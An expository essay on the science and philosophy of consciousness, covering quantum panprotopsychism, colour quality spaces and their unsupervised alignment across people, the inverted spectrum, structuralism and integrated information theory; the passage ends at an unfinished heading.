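In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem* (2024), the physicists Rodolfo Gambini and Jorge Pullin argue that the combination problem depends on an assumption from classical physics, that the properties of a whole follow from those of its parts. A pair of electrons in the singlet state has a definite total spin of zero, although neither electron has a definite spin. Describing a classical system of N particles takes 6N numbers, three for each particle's position and three for its velocity. A system of n entangled spins has 2ⁿ independent states, which is 1,024 for ten spins and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Gambini and Pullin look for a quantum system in the brain that is separate from the nerve cells but interacts with them, since they don't expect the cells themselves to be in large-scale quantum states.

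They use this to answer several parts of the problem. A few basic qualities seemed too few to produce all the colours, tastes and sounds, but entangled systems have an enormous number of properties. The grain disappears because the entangled parts no longer have states of their own. Gambini and Pullin (2024), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*, give James a similar answer. They hold that every quantum system in a given state is a "proto-subject" with a primitive inner side. For example, an electron on its way to a photographic plate has an inner side that lasts until it makes a dot there. When two proto-subjects become entangled they merge into one, so there are no longer several subjects to combine. In Gambini and Pullin (2025), *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism*, the system in the brain has a new perception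 when nerve cells change its state, and performs an act of will when it makes nerve cells fire.

The main difficulty is that entanglement is very common. The electrons in any atom with more than one electron are entangled, as Gambini and Pullin themselves point out, and interactions usually produce more entanglement. If every entangled system is one subject, a person's subject may extend beyond the skull, and Chalmers notes that on some interpretations of quantum mechanics it would include the whole universe. Decoherence might provide a boundary, but it comes in degrees, whereas an experience seems either to belong to a person or not.

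Having enough states for every taste doesn't show that any of them is a taste. Getting rid of the parts would explain why the red looks smooth, but not why the wall has a left and a right side. Gambini and Pullin treat this as a further problem and answer it with evolution, since animals with better-organised perceptions survive more often. This could explain why a useful structure spreads once some animals have it, but not how an entangled state comes to have the structure of a visual field.

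Their proposal also requires entangled states that last in a warm brain and extend over large regions of it. They favour a model published in 2015 by the physicist Matthew Fisher, who proposed that phosphorus nuclei store quantum information in clusters called Posner molecules, and that entangled clusters could make distant nerve cells fire in a correlated way. Fisher started from the odd result that lithium-6 and lithium-7, two forms of lithium with the same chemistry, had opposite effects on the behaviour of rats. Their nuclei differ in spin, and quantum states of the lithium-6 nucleus last for minutes, compared with seconds for lithium-7. The chemists Thomas Player and Peter Hore calculated in 2018 that entanglement between Posner molecules could last at most 37 minutes, and probably much less. Even one second would be far longer than Tegmark's estimates, which are for a different kind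 of state.

Gambini (2025), in *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe*, writes that if researchers found robust entangled states coupled to the firing of nerve cells, some form of panprotopsychism would be extremely plausible. That is too strong, because quantum effects may also help birds navigate, and that doesn't suggest that a bird's compass feels anything. Better evidence would be entanglement that disappears when an anaesthetic takes effect, returns when the patient wakes, and changes form as the patient's experience changes. If people stayed conscious while the entanglement was gone, that would be strong evidence against the proposal.

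*Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* (2024) outlines a series of quantum biology experiments and proposes that an experience arises whenever a superposition forms, rather than when one collapses, as Penrose holds. It also proposes that the structure of the superposition determines the quality of the experience. To test this, researchers would need to describe the structure of experience without first assuming which physical state it matches.

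## Measuring the structure of experience

Psychologists can describe the structure of experience without knowing anything about the brain, because people can compare experiences that they can't describe. Few people could explain what turquoise looks like to someone who had never seen it, but nearly everyone agrees that it looks more like green than like red. A researcher with enough of these comparisons can work out how all the colours are arranged by similarity, as a surveyor can map a county from the distances between its towns.

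A quality space is a mathematical space whose points are qualities and whose distances are felt differences between them. Painters and printers have long used similar colour charts, such as the Munsell system, and the philosophers Austen Clark and David Rosenthal brought the idea into the study of consciousness in the early 1990s. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (Lee-Youngzie et al., 2026) describes an approach that goes further and defines a quality by its place in such a space. On this approach, the redness of red consists in its similarity relations to all the other colours, such as being more similar to orange than to blue.

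Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, hopes that these methods will make theories of consciousness easier to test. He cites a list of 39 theories and thinks that most theories predict only whether a person consciously perceives something. Such a theory is easy to invent, since one only has to pick a feature of brain activity and propose that it marks the conscious cases. A theory that also had to predict that orange lies between red and yellow, and how far it is from each, could be wrong in many more ways.

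### From ratings to a space

Suppose a man rates how different three colours look, on a scale from 0 for no difference to 7 for the greatest difference. His ratings form a distance matrix:

| | Red | Orange | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Orange | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Blue | 7 | 6 | 0 |

A triangle with sides of 2, 6 and 7 fits these ratings exactly, so it is his quality space for the three colours. Its orientation doesn't matter, because only the distances mean anything.

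With many colours, no arrangement of points matches the ratings perfectly, so the researcher looks for the one whose distances come closest to them, usually by minimising the sum of the squared errors. She can also use this arrangement to estimate distances for pairs that nobody rated.

A quality space treats felt differences as distances, so it assumes that A is as far from B as B is from A. People don't always judge that way. In an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, people find North Korea more similar to China than China is to North Korea. *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis* (2025) reports that researchers have repeatedly found such asymmetries for colours, faces and objects but seldom take them into account. A quality space therefore only approximates people's similarity judgments, and whether it captures how the colours feel is a separate question.

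### Comparing two people without matching their colours first

Researchers usually compare two people's ratings pair by pair, setting his number for red and orange beside hers. This assumes that the red patch gives both of them corresponding experiences, which is what the comparison is meant to test. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) avoid the assumption by removing the colour names and fitting one space to the other by shape alone. They call this unsupervised alignment.

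Their tool is Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. Let D(i, j) be the distance between colours i and j in his space, and D′(k, l) the distance between colours k and l in hers. A plan Γ assigns his colours to hers, and Γ(i, k) is the share of his colour i that goes to her colour k. The best plan is the one with the lowest cost:

cost(Γ) = Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² × Γ(i, k) × Γ(j, l), summed over all i, j, k and l

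Each of the n colours has a weight of 1/n, so its shares must add up to 1/n. We take two of his colours and two of hers, square the difference between the two distances, and weight the result by how much the plan pairs his two colours with her two. The total is small if the plan matches colours that are close together in his space with colours that are equally close together in hers. The formula never compares one of his colours directly with one of hers.

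Suppose a woman rates the same three patches and gives 3 to red and orange, 6 to orange and blue, and 7 to red and blue. There are six ways to pair his colours with hers one to one. The table lists the squared disagreements for his red and orange, his orange and blue, and his red and blue, in that order.

| Her partners for his red, orange and blue | Squared disagreements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| red, orange, blue | 1 + 0 + 0 | 0.22 |
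| orange, red, blue | 1 + 1 + 1 | 0.67 |
| blue, orange, red | 16 + 9 + 0 | 5.56 |
| orange, blue, red | 16 + 1 + 16 | 7.33 |
| blue, red, orange | 25 + 9 + 1 | 7.78 |
| red, blue, orange | 25 + 0 + 16 | 9.11 |

The cost is the sum of the squared disagreements times 2/9, because each pair counts twice in the formula (red with orange, and orange with red) and each of the two assignments has a weight of 1/3. Plans may also split a colour between several partners, but here all such plans have a cost above 0.22.

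The ordinary pairing fits slightly better. If the woman had given 7 to orange and blue and 6 to red and blue, the plan that swaps red and orange would have fit better, and we would have to conclude that his red occupies the place of her orange.

Three colours allow six pairings, but 93 colours allow about 10¹⁴⁴, too many to check. Kawakita and colleagues therefore have a computer start from a random plan and improve it step by step. They repeat this 200 times with different starting points and settings, and keep the plan with the smallest mismatch. Only then do they restore the names of the colours, to see how many the plan matched with their counterparts.

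### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita and colleagues recruited native English speakers online. After screening, they had 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who were colour-blind, nearly all of them probably red-green colour-blind. They excluded more than half of the 548 volunteers who had described themselves as colour-blind. Some read too many of the numbers in a standard colour-blindness test. Others failed altered plates that colour-blind people can read, which suggested that they were pretending.

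In each trial, two coloured discs appeared on a grey background for a quarter of a second, and the participant then rated how different they were. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Each person rated at most 162 of these, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time, using 75 ratings from each, to get one quality space per group. They drew pairs of groups at random 20 times for each comparison, and the table gives the averages.

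| Groups compared | Own counterpart is the best match | Among the best three | Among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

When two groups had the same kind of colour vision, the method matched about half of the colours to their exact counterparts and most of the rest to similar colours. It did little better than chance when matching colours between typical and colour-blind groups.

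The colour spaces of the typical and colour-blind groups did not fit together, probably because reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind space and far apart in the typical one. A pair-by-pair comparison would have suggested substantial agreement, since the distances for one typical group and one colour-blind group had a correlation of 0.66. Kawakita and colleagues also ran simulations in which the correlation was always about 0.7, but the alignment ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

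Kawakita and colleagues accept that people's knowledge of colour words, and not just how the colours look, may affect their ratings. This knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because colour-blind English speakers know the same words, and their space should have matched the typical one if the ratings came only from vocabulary. Part of the mismatch might come from a difference in method, since the colour-blind group used a scale from −4 to 4 without a zero. However, both scales had eight steps, and it is hard to see how the change could bring red next to green.

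The pooling is a more serious limitation. Each space combines answers from 128 people who mostly rated different pairs, so it isn't any one person's quality space. If two or three people in a group had very unusual colour experience, their ratings would barely affect the result. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that aligning individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person. Togashi and colleagues address individual alignment in a 2026 preprint, *Robust individual alignment of color qualia structures*, and also aim to classify unusual kinds of colour experience by their structure.

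Children can do a simpler version of the task. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes how Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues had children compare nine colours on a touch screen, using a four-point scale. The researchers compared children aged 3 to 12 in Japan and 6 to 8 in China with Japanese adults. About half of the three-year-olds finished the task and gave reliable answers. The quality spaces were much alike across ages and in both countries, though ratings for some pairs changed with age.

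Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age, and do they reveal anything about qualia?*, argue that the changes with age could be noise. If adults always rate red and blue as 1, the lowest score on a four-point scale, a child who experiences the colours exactly as they do but answers at random a fifth of the time will average 1.3, because random answers average 2.5. Bosten and Franklin simulated children by adding noise to adults' answers, with more noise for younger ages, and reproduced the reported changes. Their criticism removes the evidence that colour experience develops during childhood, which slightly simplifies Moriguchi's main conclusion that its structure is present early.

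Bosten and Franklin also object, more fundamentally, that the task cannot isolate experience. Colour information passes through many stages between the eye and a spoken answer, and a difference at any stage could change the similarity ratings. Models of the basic colour signals early in the visual system also already predict the ratings well. The objection is a good reason for caution in explaining differences between people. It doesn't show that the ratings fail to describe experience, because the felt differences between colours could have the same structure as those early signals.

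Language models have no eyes, yet they rate the similarity of colours much as people do. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4's ratings align well with those of people with typical colour vision, and that the older GPT-3.5's align less well. In the published version, Kawakita and colleagues (2024), *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, only one of the 93 colours was matched to its counterpart when they aligned GPT-4 with colour-blind people, which is chance level. A 2026 study, *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, compared how strongly GPT-4 and 720 students associate particular colours with particular concepts. If having the right structure were enough for having the quality, GPT-4 would see red, and its red would be more like a typical person's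 than a colour-blind person's is. Kawakita and colleagues reject this inference because they hold that matching structure is necessary but not sufficient for having the same experience. Someone who believes that quality is structure can reject it too, because the relations hold among the model's answers, and nobody has shown that they hold among experiences. Structure might determine which quality an experience has without determining whether there is any experience.

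### The inverted spectrum

John Locke imagined two people whose colour experiences are systematically reversed, so that a ripe tomato looks to one the way fresh grass looks to the other. Both learned the word "red" from people pointing at things like tomatoes, so both call the tomato red, and it seems that nobody could ever detect the difference.

Whether anyone could detect inverted colour experience depends on whether colour space has symmetries. Suppose first that the hues lie on a perfectly even circle, with red opposite green and yellow opposite blue. One woman's experience differs from everyone else's by a flip that exchanges red and green and leaves yellow and blue alone, so tomatoes look green to her and an orange looks yellowish green. The flip preserves the distance between every pair of hues. For example, green is as far from yellowish green as red is from orange. Her similarity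 ratings would therefore match everyone else's, and alignment would pair her experience of a tomato with theirs, so perfect alignment would be no evidence against inversion if the circle were even.

In *Qualitative Structure, Automorphism Groups and Private Language*, Kleiner concludes that if colour space has symmetries, a colour word can mean the same thing for different people only if it refers to something those symmetries leave unchanged. On the even circle, "opposite hues" meets this condition, since opposites stay opposite after any turn or flip, but "red" doesn't.

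The colours people see aren't arranged so evenly. The most vivid yellow is very light, while the most vivid blue is quite dark. A man whose yellow and blue were exchanged would say that a lemon looks closer to black than cobalt paint does, and other people would soon notice. Exchanging red and green is harder to detect, but it can go unnoticed only if red and green are equally far from yellow, blue, white and black, and the same holds for all the shades in between. Kleiner points out that CIELAB, the standard mathematical model of colour space, is very uneven and may have few symmetries or none. If we also count the feelings that go with colours, such as finding red more exciting than green, even fewer symmetries are likely to remain.

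If colour space has no symmetries, any rearrangement of the colours would show up in people's ratings. Two people's experiences could still differ, because one person might have different qualities altogether, rather than the same qualities in different places. We can imagine a man whose colour experiences are all unlike anyone else's but stand in the same uneven pattern, just as a lopsided bronze statue and its plaster cast have the same shape. Symmetry is irrelevant to this case, because no quality has changed places with another. Allen makes a related objection to Kawakita and colleagues' work in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, arguing that if one person sees red differently from another, that person may see every other colour differently too, with all the relations between colours unchanged.

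We therefore need two further claims to get from matching ratings to "your red is my red". The first, which researchers can test, is that colour space has no symmetries. The second is that two people whose experiences have the same structure can't differ in the qualities of those experiences. Similarity experiments can't test this second claim, because people who differed in this way would still give the same ratings.

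### The Yoneda lemma

The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya, who worked on both the 93-colour study and the study of children, argues for the second claim with his colleague Hayato Saigo. Their argument uses the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, which studies objects through the arrows between them. An arrow from a to b and an arrow from b to c combine to give an arrow from a to c. The lemma implies that two objects are isomorphic if they have the same arrows coming in from every object and these arrows combine in the same way.

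Whole numbers, for example, can be linked by drawing an arrow from one to another whenever the first divides the second. The arrows into 12 come from 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and no other number has arrows from exactly these, so the list identifies 12 without any account of what 12 is in itself. According to Hendren and colleagues, Tsuchiya and Saigo treat qualities in the same way, so that red's relations to other experiences together fully characterise red. This would explain why researchers can learn about redness by asking people to compare colours, without asking anyone to describe red.

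Similarity doesn't quite fit the definition of an arrow, since red resembles orange and orange resembles yellow, but red doesn't much resemble yellow. The usual fix is to label each arrow with a distance. If the distance from red to orange is 2 and from orange to yellow is 3, the route from red to yellow through orange is 5, and the direct distance may be shorter. The distance from A to B can also differ from the distance from B to A, so this version can represent Tversky's asymmetries better than an ordinary space can.

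The argument still has a weakness, because the list for 12 refers to other numbers by name. If a drawing showed all the arrows but didn't name the points, nobody could tell which point is 12 and which is 18. Swapping the factors 2 and 3 in every number makes 12 (2 × 2 × 3) trade places with 18 (3 × 3 × 2), and 4 with 9, but the pattern of arrows stays the same.

The Yoneda lemma lets us identify an object by its relations only if we already know which the other objects are. I can single out my red by its relations to my orange and my blue. To single out your red, I would have to know which of your experiences are orange and blue, and I know these no better than I know your red. The lemma also applies only within a single category, and two people's experiences form separate categories until someone explains what an arrow from one person's experience to the other's would be. The lemma makes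 precise the idea that relations can pin down a quality, but it doesn't solve the problem of the inverted spectrum. It also doesn't rule out a person whose qualities are entirely different from mine, because isomorphic objects need not be the same object.

### Only structure known, or only structure there

Kleiner calls an approach *structural* if it uses mathematical structure to describe experience, and *structuralist* if it also assumes that each quality has a place in the structure that no other quality could occupy. He shows that this assumption is true exactly when the structure has no symmetries apart from leaving everything as it is. Most of the quality spaces that scientists use have other symmetries. On a flat plane, for example, every point has the same relations to the rest as any other point.

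A structural approach therefore does not commit anyone to physicalism. A dualist, an idealist or a panpsychist could use Kawakita and colleagues' space. The panpsychist would say that its points are experiences with natures of their own and that the distances are some of the relations between them.

*Epistemic* structuralists about experience hold that structure is all we can know of it, whether through science or introspection. *Ontic* structuralists hold that structure is all there is to experience, so experiences have no intrinsic or private qualities. The names come from the two kinds of structural realism about physics that go back to Worrall and Ladyman.

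Similarity experiments can't establish the epistemic claim, because participants answer only questions about how experiences compare and so report only relations, whatever else they know. The panpsychist Galen Strawson, who thinks that to have an experience is already to know what it is like, can accept every result so far. It is much easier to defend the weaker claim that structure is all one person can learn about *another* person's experience by comparing ratings. The absence of symmetries guarantees that each quality has its own place in the structure, but the ontic claim also requires that a quality be nothing more than its place. Anyone who makes the ontic claim also has to answer Newman's objection by saying which relations count without relying on the felt qualities of what they relate.

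The ontic claim, if true, might help Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. Kleiner suggests that if she knew the structure of red, and structure were enough to identify an experience, she might be able to work out where red belongs in relation to experiences she has had. In the eighteenth century, David Hume considered an easier case, a man who has seen every shade of blue except one. Hume thought the man could supply the missing shade from his imagination. He has seen the shades on either side of it, and he knows from the structure that it lies between them. Mary knows only black, white and the greys, which all lie along one line. She can know from the structure that red lies off this line, and how far off, but nothing she has experienced lies in that direction. A sceptic about structure will say that this distance is all she learns, and that she still doesn't know what red looks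 like.

### From experience to the brain

Ontic structuralism becomes a research programme when it is combined with a claim about the brain. The philosopher Holger Lyre, whose answer to Newman relied on the causal link between the senses and the world, calls his version neurophenomenal structuralism. Lyre and the philosophers Sascha Fink and Lukas Kob hold that nothing "over and above" an experience's place in a structure determines what it is like, and that the structure of experience reappears in the structure of brain activity. If this is right, a brain process that corresponds to colour experience must match the structure of that experience, not just correlate with it.

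An fMRI study by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger (2009), which Fink, Kob and Lyre discuss, shows why the difference matters. The researchers tried to identify which of several colours a participant was seeing from the activity in each visual area, and they did this best in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. But the similarities between activity patterns in V1 didn't match the similarities between the colours. In two later areas, V4 and VO1, similar colours produced similar patterns, which formed a sequence like that of the hues. Activity in V1 therefore tracks colour experience, at least for these stimuli, while activity in V4 and VO1 also comes close to matching its structure. On Lyre's view, this makes V4 and VO1 better candidates than V1 for where colour experience arises.

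The test can rule out candidates but can't confirm one. A printed colour chart is also arranged by how colours look, but nobody thinks it sees them. V4 might also inherit its arrangement from another area, or pass it on to one where the experience occurs. Kleiner raises a more basic objection, that researchers often assume an isomorphism between brain and experience because isomorphisms are common in mathematics, and still need to justify the assumption.

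Some researchers are testing for such a correspondence instead of assuming it. In *Common Phenomenal and Neural Substrate Geometry in Visual Motion Perception*, Robinson and colleagues (2025) extend the method from colour to moving images, and argue that the experience of motion and the brain activity behind it share a geometry. If results like this held up across many kinds of experience, they would be good evidence that brain activity matches experience in structure. They would also be compatible with dualism, since laws of nature might produce experiences with the same structure as the brain activity that causes them.

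Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026), in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, take the correspondence as a working hypothesis and use it to ask why seeing a colour is so unlike hearing a note. Their answer is based on symmetries in how the brain encodes what it senses. Moving steadily round the hues leads back to the starting hue, whereas raising the pitch of a note never leads back to the starting pitch. The rotations of a circle and the translations along an endless line form groups that are not isomorphic. Oizumi and colleagues propose that differences like this one account for the basic differences between the senses.

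A network has the required symmetry, called equivariance, if transforming an input and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding the input and then applying a corresponding change to the network's activity. In symbols, f(g·x) = ρ(g)·f(x), where x is the input, g the transformation, f the encoding, and ρ(g) the corresponding change in activity. If x is a picture of a cat and g moves it to the right, then encoding the moved picture gives the same activity as encoding the original and applying ρ(g). This property divides the network's possible states into families. One family contains the states that represent the same cat in different positions, and another contains the states that represent a dog.

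The arrangement within a family comes from the transformations, so it should have the same basic form in any two people whose brains have the same symmetries. The arrangement of the families themselves depends on what each person has learned. The division therefore leads to the prediction that two people should agree closely about how positions relate to one another, but may disagree about whether a wolf is more like a dog or a fox. Oizumi and colleagues add that real brains have such symmetries only approximately, and that a quality space can still be lopsided.

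Symmetry alone can't explain the difference between the senses, because different kinds of experience can share a symmetry group. Hues form a circle, and so do the directions in which a dot can move, but seeing a dot drift left is nothing like seeing red. Oizumi and colleagues say only that the group constrains what kind of experience it is. They don't offer it as a test of whether a system has experience, and their theory applies to systems we already have reason to think are conscious.

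## Integrated information theory: the claim that all quality is structure

Tononi, unlike Oizumi and colleagues, wants his integrated information theory to settle which systems have experience, how much they have and what it is like. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) traces the theory to a hypothesis that Tononi and the biologist Gerald Edelman published in 1998. The hypothesis was that every experience is a unified whole and one of a vast number of possible experiences, and that the activity of the nerve cells behind it should have both features. Tononi turned this into a theory of consciousness in 2004 and has revised it several times.

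The theory's central claim is that all quality is structure. Hendren and colleagues contrast it with Russell and Eddington's view that physics leaves out what things are in themselves, a view they call a "trope" of twentieth-century philosophy of science. They admit that "intrinsic structure" sounds like a contradiction to anyone who starts from matter, since we can divide material things until we reach electrons with mass and charge. But the experience of reading a page exists for the reader, whatever it means to anybody else. It also has parts, because one word is to the left of another and the last word seems more recent than the first. Tononi's group therefore starts from experience and works towards the physical world.

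### Five properties and their causal counterparts

Integrated information theory starts from the premise that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having an experience of doubting. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. Their example is waking from dreamless sleep and seeing a white wall, a bed and one's own body. For each property, they state a requirement on the physical system behind the experience. They count something as physical if it has cause-effect power, meaning it can both affect other things and be affected by them.

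| Property | In the waking person's experience | What the physical system must be like |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for the person who has it | Its units affect one another, and not just things outside |
| Information | It is this experience, with a white wall | Its present state picks out one particular cause and one particular effect |
| Integration | The left side of the room isn't a separate experience from the right | Any division into parts would lose some of its cause-effect power |
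| Exclusion | It includes the scene in front, but not the wall behind | One definite set of units, the one with the highest integrated information |
| Composition | The body is on the bed, and the bed is in the room | Its subsets have causes and effects of their own, which overlap |

To find these properties, Albantakis and colleagues try to imagine an experience without them. Someone who tries to imagine an experience that isn't unified ends up imagining two experiences, each unified. Space, time and the sense of self fail this test, because we can imagine experiences that lack them.

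Exclusion has weaker support. Barrett and colleagues find it a reasonable assumption but say it isn't obvious from introspection. Yet the theory depends heavily on it, because exclusion is Tononi's reason for saying that only one of a brain's many overlapping systems has an experience.

The step from the properties to the physical requirements is also open to doubt. Albantakis and colleagues present it as an inference to a good explanation rather than a deduction. A dualist could agree that every experience is unified and still hold that a law of nature produces experience from nerve cells that barely interact.

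### Two lamps, then three

Two lamps can illustrate integrated information. Suppose that once a second, each lamp takes on the state the other had a second earlier. If the left lamp is on and the right one is off, a second later the left one is off and the right one is on. The pair has four possible states, which Tononi's method treats as equally likely beforehand. The present state determines the next one, and specifying one of four states takes two bits of information. But each lamp's own state gives no information about its next state, which depends entirely on the other lamp. The lamps taken singly account for none of the two bits, so the pair has two bits of integrated information.

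If we rewire the lamps so that each keeps its own state, the pair's present state still determines its next state, which is again two bits of information. But each lamp now accounts for one bit by itself, so the pair as a whole adds none. By Tononi's standard, the rewired lamps are two systems rather than one.

This is a simplified calculation. The published version also covers what the present state implies about the past, and finds the division that disrupts the system least.

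Now suppose all the lamps are off. Under either wiring they stay off, so an observer who only watched them would never see a difference. According to the theory, the first pair is still one system and the rewired pair is two, because of what *would* happen if somebody switched a lamp on. Tononi ties experience to this network of possible causes and effects. Activity matters only as the network's current state, and being off is also a state.

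To find out what has experience, a researcher would calculate the integrated information of every set of units and select any set that scores higher than all the sets overlapping it. Tononi's group calls such a set a complex. The lamps that copy each other form one complex. Each rewired lamp is a complex by itself, so the theory implies that each has its own experience, presumably of the simplest possible kind.

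The last step, which Tononi's group calls unfolding, is supposed to give the quality of the experience. Suppose three lamps stand in a row, and the next state of each depends on its own present state and its neighbours'. The lamps form seven subsets: three single lamps, three pairs and the whole row. Barrett and colleagues explain a short cut for simple networks like this, in which a subset counts only if every way of dividing it in two cuts a direct connection. The left and right lamps have no direct connection, so that pair does not count.

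Six subsets remain, and Tononi's group calls their causes and effects *distinctions*. The overlaps between distinctions are *relations*. Ten of the fifteen possible pairs overlap. For example, left-and-middle overlaps with middle-and-right at the middle lamp. The distinctions and relations together make up the Φ-structure. Φ is the sum of their integrated information, and Tononi takes it to measure how much experience the system has.

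The calculation soon becomes impossible as the system grows. A system of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 subsets, so ten units have 1,023 and twenty have more than a million. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, which form about 8 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A researcher would also have to examine the ways of dividing each subset. The shortcut for grids works because their wiring is regular.

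According to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has ever computed Φ for a real physical system, and the published values are stand-ins that don't even approximate it. They also argue that Φ isn't well defined for real systems. To calculate it, a researcher has to divide the system into units, choose a time step and decide which states count, such as whether one nerve cell fires or how many cells in a group do. Tononi's rule is to make whichever choices give the highest integrated information, so the researcher would have to compare them all. Physicists' best theories describe continuous fields, which don't come divided into units, and Barrett and colleagues think integrated information theory needs reformulating to fit them.

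### Space, time and objects

Tononi's group began with visual space because people can partly take it apart by attending to it. Grasso and colleagues call its parts spots, which are regions of any size that a person can pick out, whether or not they contain anything visible. They argue that space feels extended because of three relations among spots. A large spot includes smaller ones. Neighbouring spots connect, meaning they overlap in a region that is itself a spot. Two connected spots fuse into a larger spot that contains both of them and nothing else.

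The three lamps have all these relations. The whole row includes every other subset, left-and-middle connects with middle-and-right, and those two fuse into the whole row. Nerve cells in the brain's early visual areas are wired in roughly this way in two dimensions, as a grid in which neighbours affect each other in both directions. Each subset of such a grid has its causes and its effects among the same units. Grasso and colleagues match this to the static feel of space, in which "here" stays here.

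Grasso and colleagues' account of time uses a chain whose connections run only one way. The causes of each subset then lie towards one end of the chain and its effects towards the other. They match this to the feeling that each moment slips away from now into the past. They use "an experience" to mean a single snapshot, not something that unfolds over time, and this snapshot already contains the feeling that one note of a tune came before another. They expect to find such chains in the early auditory areas and in areas that respond to visual motion.

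Grasso and colleagues propose a tree of units to account for how we experience objects. Someone who can't read sees an "s" as a curved mark, while a reader sees it both as a particular shape and as an instance of the same letter as "S". Units low in the tree respond to features, units higher up respond to particular combinations of features, and units at the top respond to any of several combinations that count as the same thing. The researchers point to the visual pathway that leads to face-selective cells, but they describe this account as still under development.

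Both papers from Tononi's group acknowledge that the theory has not yet explained colour and pain as structure. Nobody can break redness into parts by attending to it. Hendren and colleagues conjecture that each colour corresponds to a "kernel", the Φ-structure of a small and tightly connected group of cells, though they call the notion a placeholder for now. If the theory succeeds for space, time and objects, they plan to infer that red has an internal structure too and look for it in the cells, instead of starting from introspection. Similarity experiments could help identify the relevant feature of the kernels, since red should be closer to orange than to blue on that feature.

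Integrated information theory still has many structures to specify. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Titchener counted about 44,000 elementary sensations, of which 32,820 were visual. On Tononi's view, each of these that is real must have a structure that distinguishes it from the others.

Space is the best case for the claim that quality is structure, because feeling extended seems to have a lot to do with having parts that overlap and lie side by side. But suppose Ann, Ben and Cat form six committees: one for each person alone, one for Ann and Ben, one for Ben and Cat, and one for all three. The committees overlap exactly as the lamps' subsets do, yet nothing about them feels spread out. Tononi could reply that committees aren't subsets of a complex, with causes and effects of the right kind. That answer is consistent, but it means that the pattern amounts to extendedness only in a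 complex. To explain why, Tononi has to appeal to his claim that the experience and the Φ-structure are identical.

### The Rosetta Stone and the Newman problem

Kleiner reports that Chalmers has raised a "Rosetta Stone problem" for the theory, which is how to translate the mathematical structure into a description of an experience. If researchers had the complete Φ-structure of an octopus, they might recognise a large part of it as a grid and infer that the octopus experiences something like space. But another part might be a dense cluster unlike anything in a human brain, and they would not know how to describe what it is like. Even for humans, researchers have so far worked out translations only for space, time and, in outline, objects.

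Kleiner thinks the problem may be more basic, because Newman's theorem threatens to make the theory's claims about experience empty. The three lamps have six distinctions, and we could always define a relation on the six flavours of a meal that copies their overlaps, so the meal would have the lamps' structure too. If the theory requires no more than that, no translation is possible. Researchers studying an octopus can't avoid this problem, as they can with a person, by pointing to the felt relations they mean.

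Kleiner thinks the claim would gain real content under his own definition of a structure of experience, which requires a feeling that comes and goes with each relation. Hendren and colleagues argue instead that the problem affects those who define a quality purely by its relations to *other* qualities, as in the colour space. On their view each quality has a structure of its own, and red is closer to orange than to blue because of the internal structure of each colour.

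Their answer explains why similarity experiments come out as they do, but it raises Newman's question again within the quality: if red consists of distinctions and relations, which relations are they? This isn't very difficult to specify on the physical side, where the relations are overlaps between causes and effects rather than arbitrary lists. For the experience of space, Tononi's group can point to felt inclusion, since anyone can check that a small spot seems to lie within a larger one. They can point to nothing similar for red, because people find no parts in it when they introspect. Until someone discovers what a red kernel contains, the claim that red has an internal structure is open to exactly the charge that Kleiner makes.

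### A description of physics or of experience

Anyone who has the full table of how a system's states lead to one another can calculate its Φ-structure, at least in principle. The Φ-structure therefore contains no physical information that the table lacks, and a physicist who wanted to predict the lamps would not need it. The new part is the choice of what to calculate. Tononi's group uses equal starting probabilities, searches for the highest score and lists the subsets because it thinks that experience is intrinsic, definite and composed of parts. Nobody would have written down this mathematical description of the physical world without first reflecting on experience.

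Hendren and colleagues regard this as the theory's main strength. They think a scientist who starts from brain processes and declares them identical to experiences will always seem to be asserting a brute fact, which is roughly Chalmers's complaint about theft and honest toil. They say the identity in their theory isn't brute, because they built the physical description to match the experience step by step. Albantakis and colleagues present the identity as explanatory, meaning that the structure of causes and effects accounts for every property of the experience with nothing added.

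This makes the identity better motivated than a bare correlation between pain and C-fibres. But it doesn't let anyone deduce experience from physics, and Tononi's group doesn't claim it does. With an impossibly fast computer, Mary could use her black-and-white books to calculate the Φ-structure of a person looking at a tomato. To conclude that this structure is an experience, she would need the identity, which Tononi's group reached by starting from experiences. To learn what red is like, she would also need to recognise redness in a kernel that nobody has described.

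The philosopher Garrett Mindt has used the theory against Chalmers's premise that structure and dynamics can only yield more structure and dynamics. He argues that Chalmers considered only the structure that outside observers describe, and that a system's intrinsic structure may be different enough to explain experience. The dispute is then about whether being intrinsic changes what structure can explain. The lamps' Φ-structure includes what they would do to each other, but it still consists of parts, causes and overlaps.

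### Whether it is panpsychism

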